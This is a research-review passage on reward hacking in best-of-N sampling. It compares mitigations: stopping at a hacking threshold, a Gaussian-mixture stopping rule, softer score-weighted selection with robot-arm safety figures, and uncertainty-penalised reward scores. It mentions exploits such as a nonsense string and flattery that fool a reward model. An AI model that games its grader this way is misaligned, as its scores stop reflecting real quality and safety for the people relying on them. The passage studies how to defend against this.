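An optimist can point out that best-of-N selects from the model's own proposals, so if those are mostly honest, a small N can't make a very rare exploit common. The robot results also show that search with a flawed verifier can do more good than harm on average. On this view, best-of-N has a safe operating range, and the practical problem is to stay within it.

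One way to do this is to stop early. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls the point where further search stops helping the *hacking threshold*. True reward changes direction at most once as search gets stronger, so the threshold should be easy to find, but only for someone who can measure true reward.

Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores, treats the group with the higher mean as correct, and stops sampling when wrong answers are about to dominate. This works only if correct answers score higher on average. When the judge consistently gives an exploit higher scores, the rule treats the exploit as correct.

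Choosing less aggressively also helps. Khattar and colleagues tried picking candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. When the simulated arm was too weak, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% at N = 75 and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With position noise, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every kind of error. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress helped in the hardest tasks near people, but made both measures worse when the simulated arm was too weak.

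*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes lowering the score of unfamiliar replies. The method estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each reply, subtracts that from the score, and picks the reply with the highest result. With this method, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as N grew. This is probably the most promising answer to exploits like the nonsense string, which look nothing like the reward model's training data. It would help less against flattery, which is familiar enough that the reward model may give it a wrong score with low estimated uncertainty.
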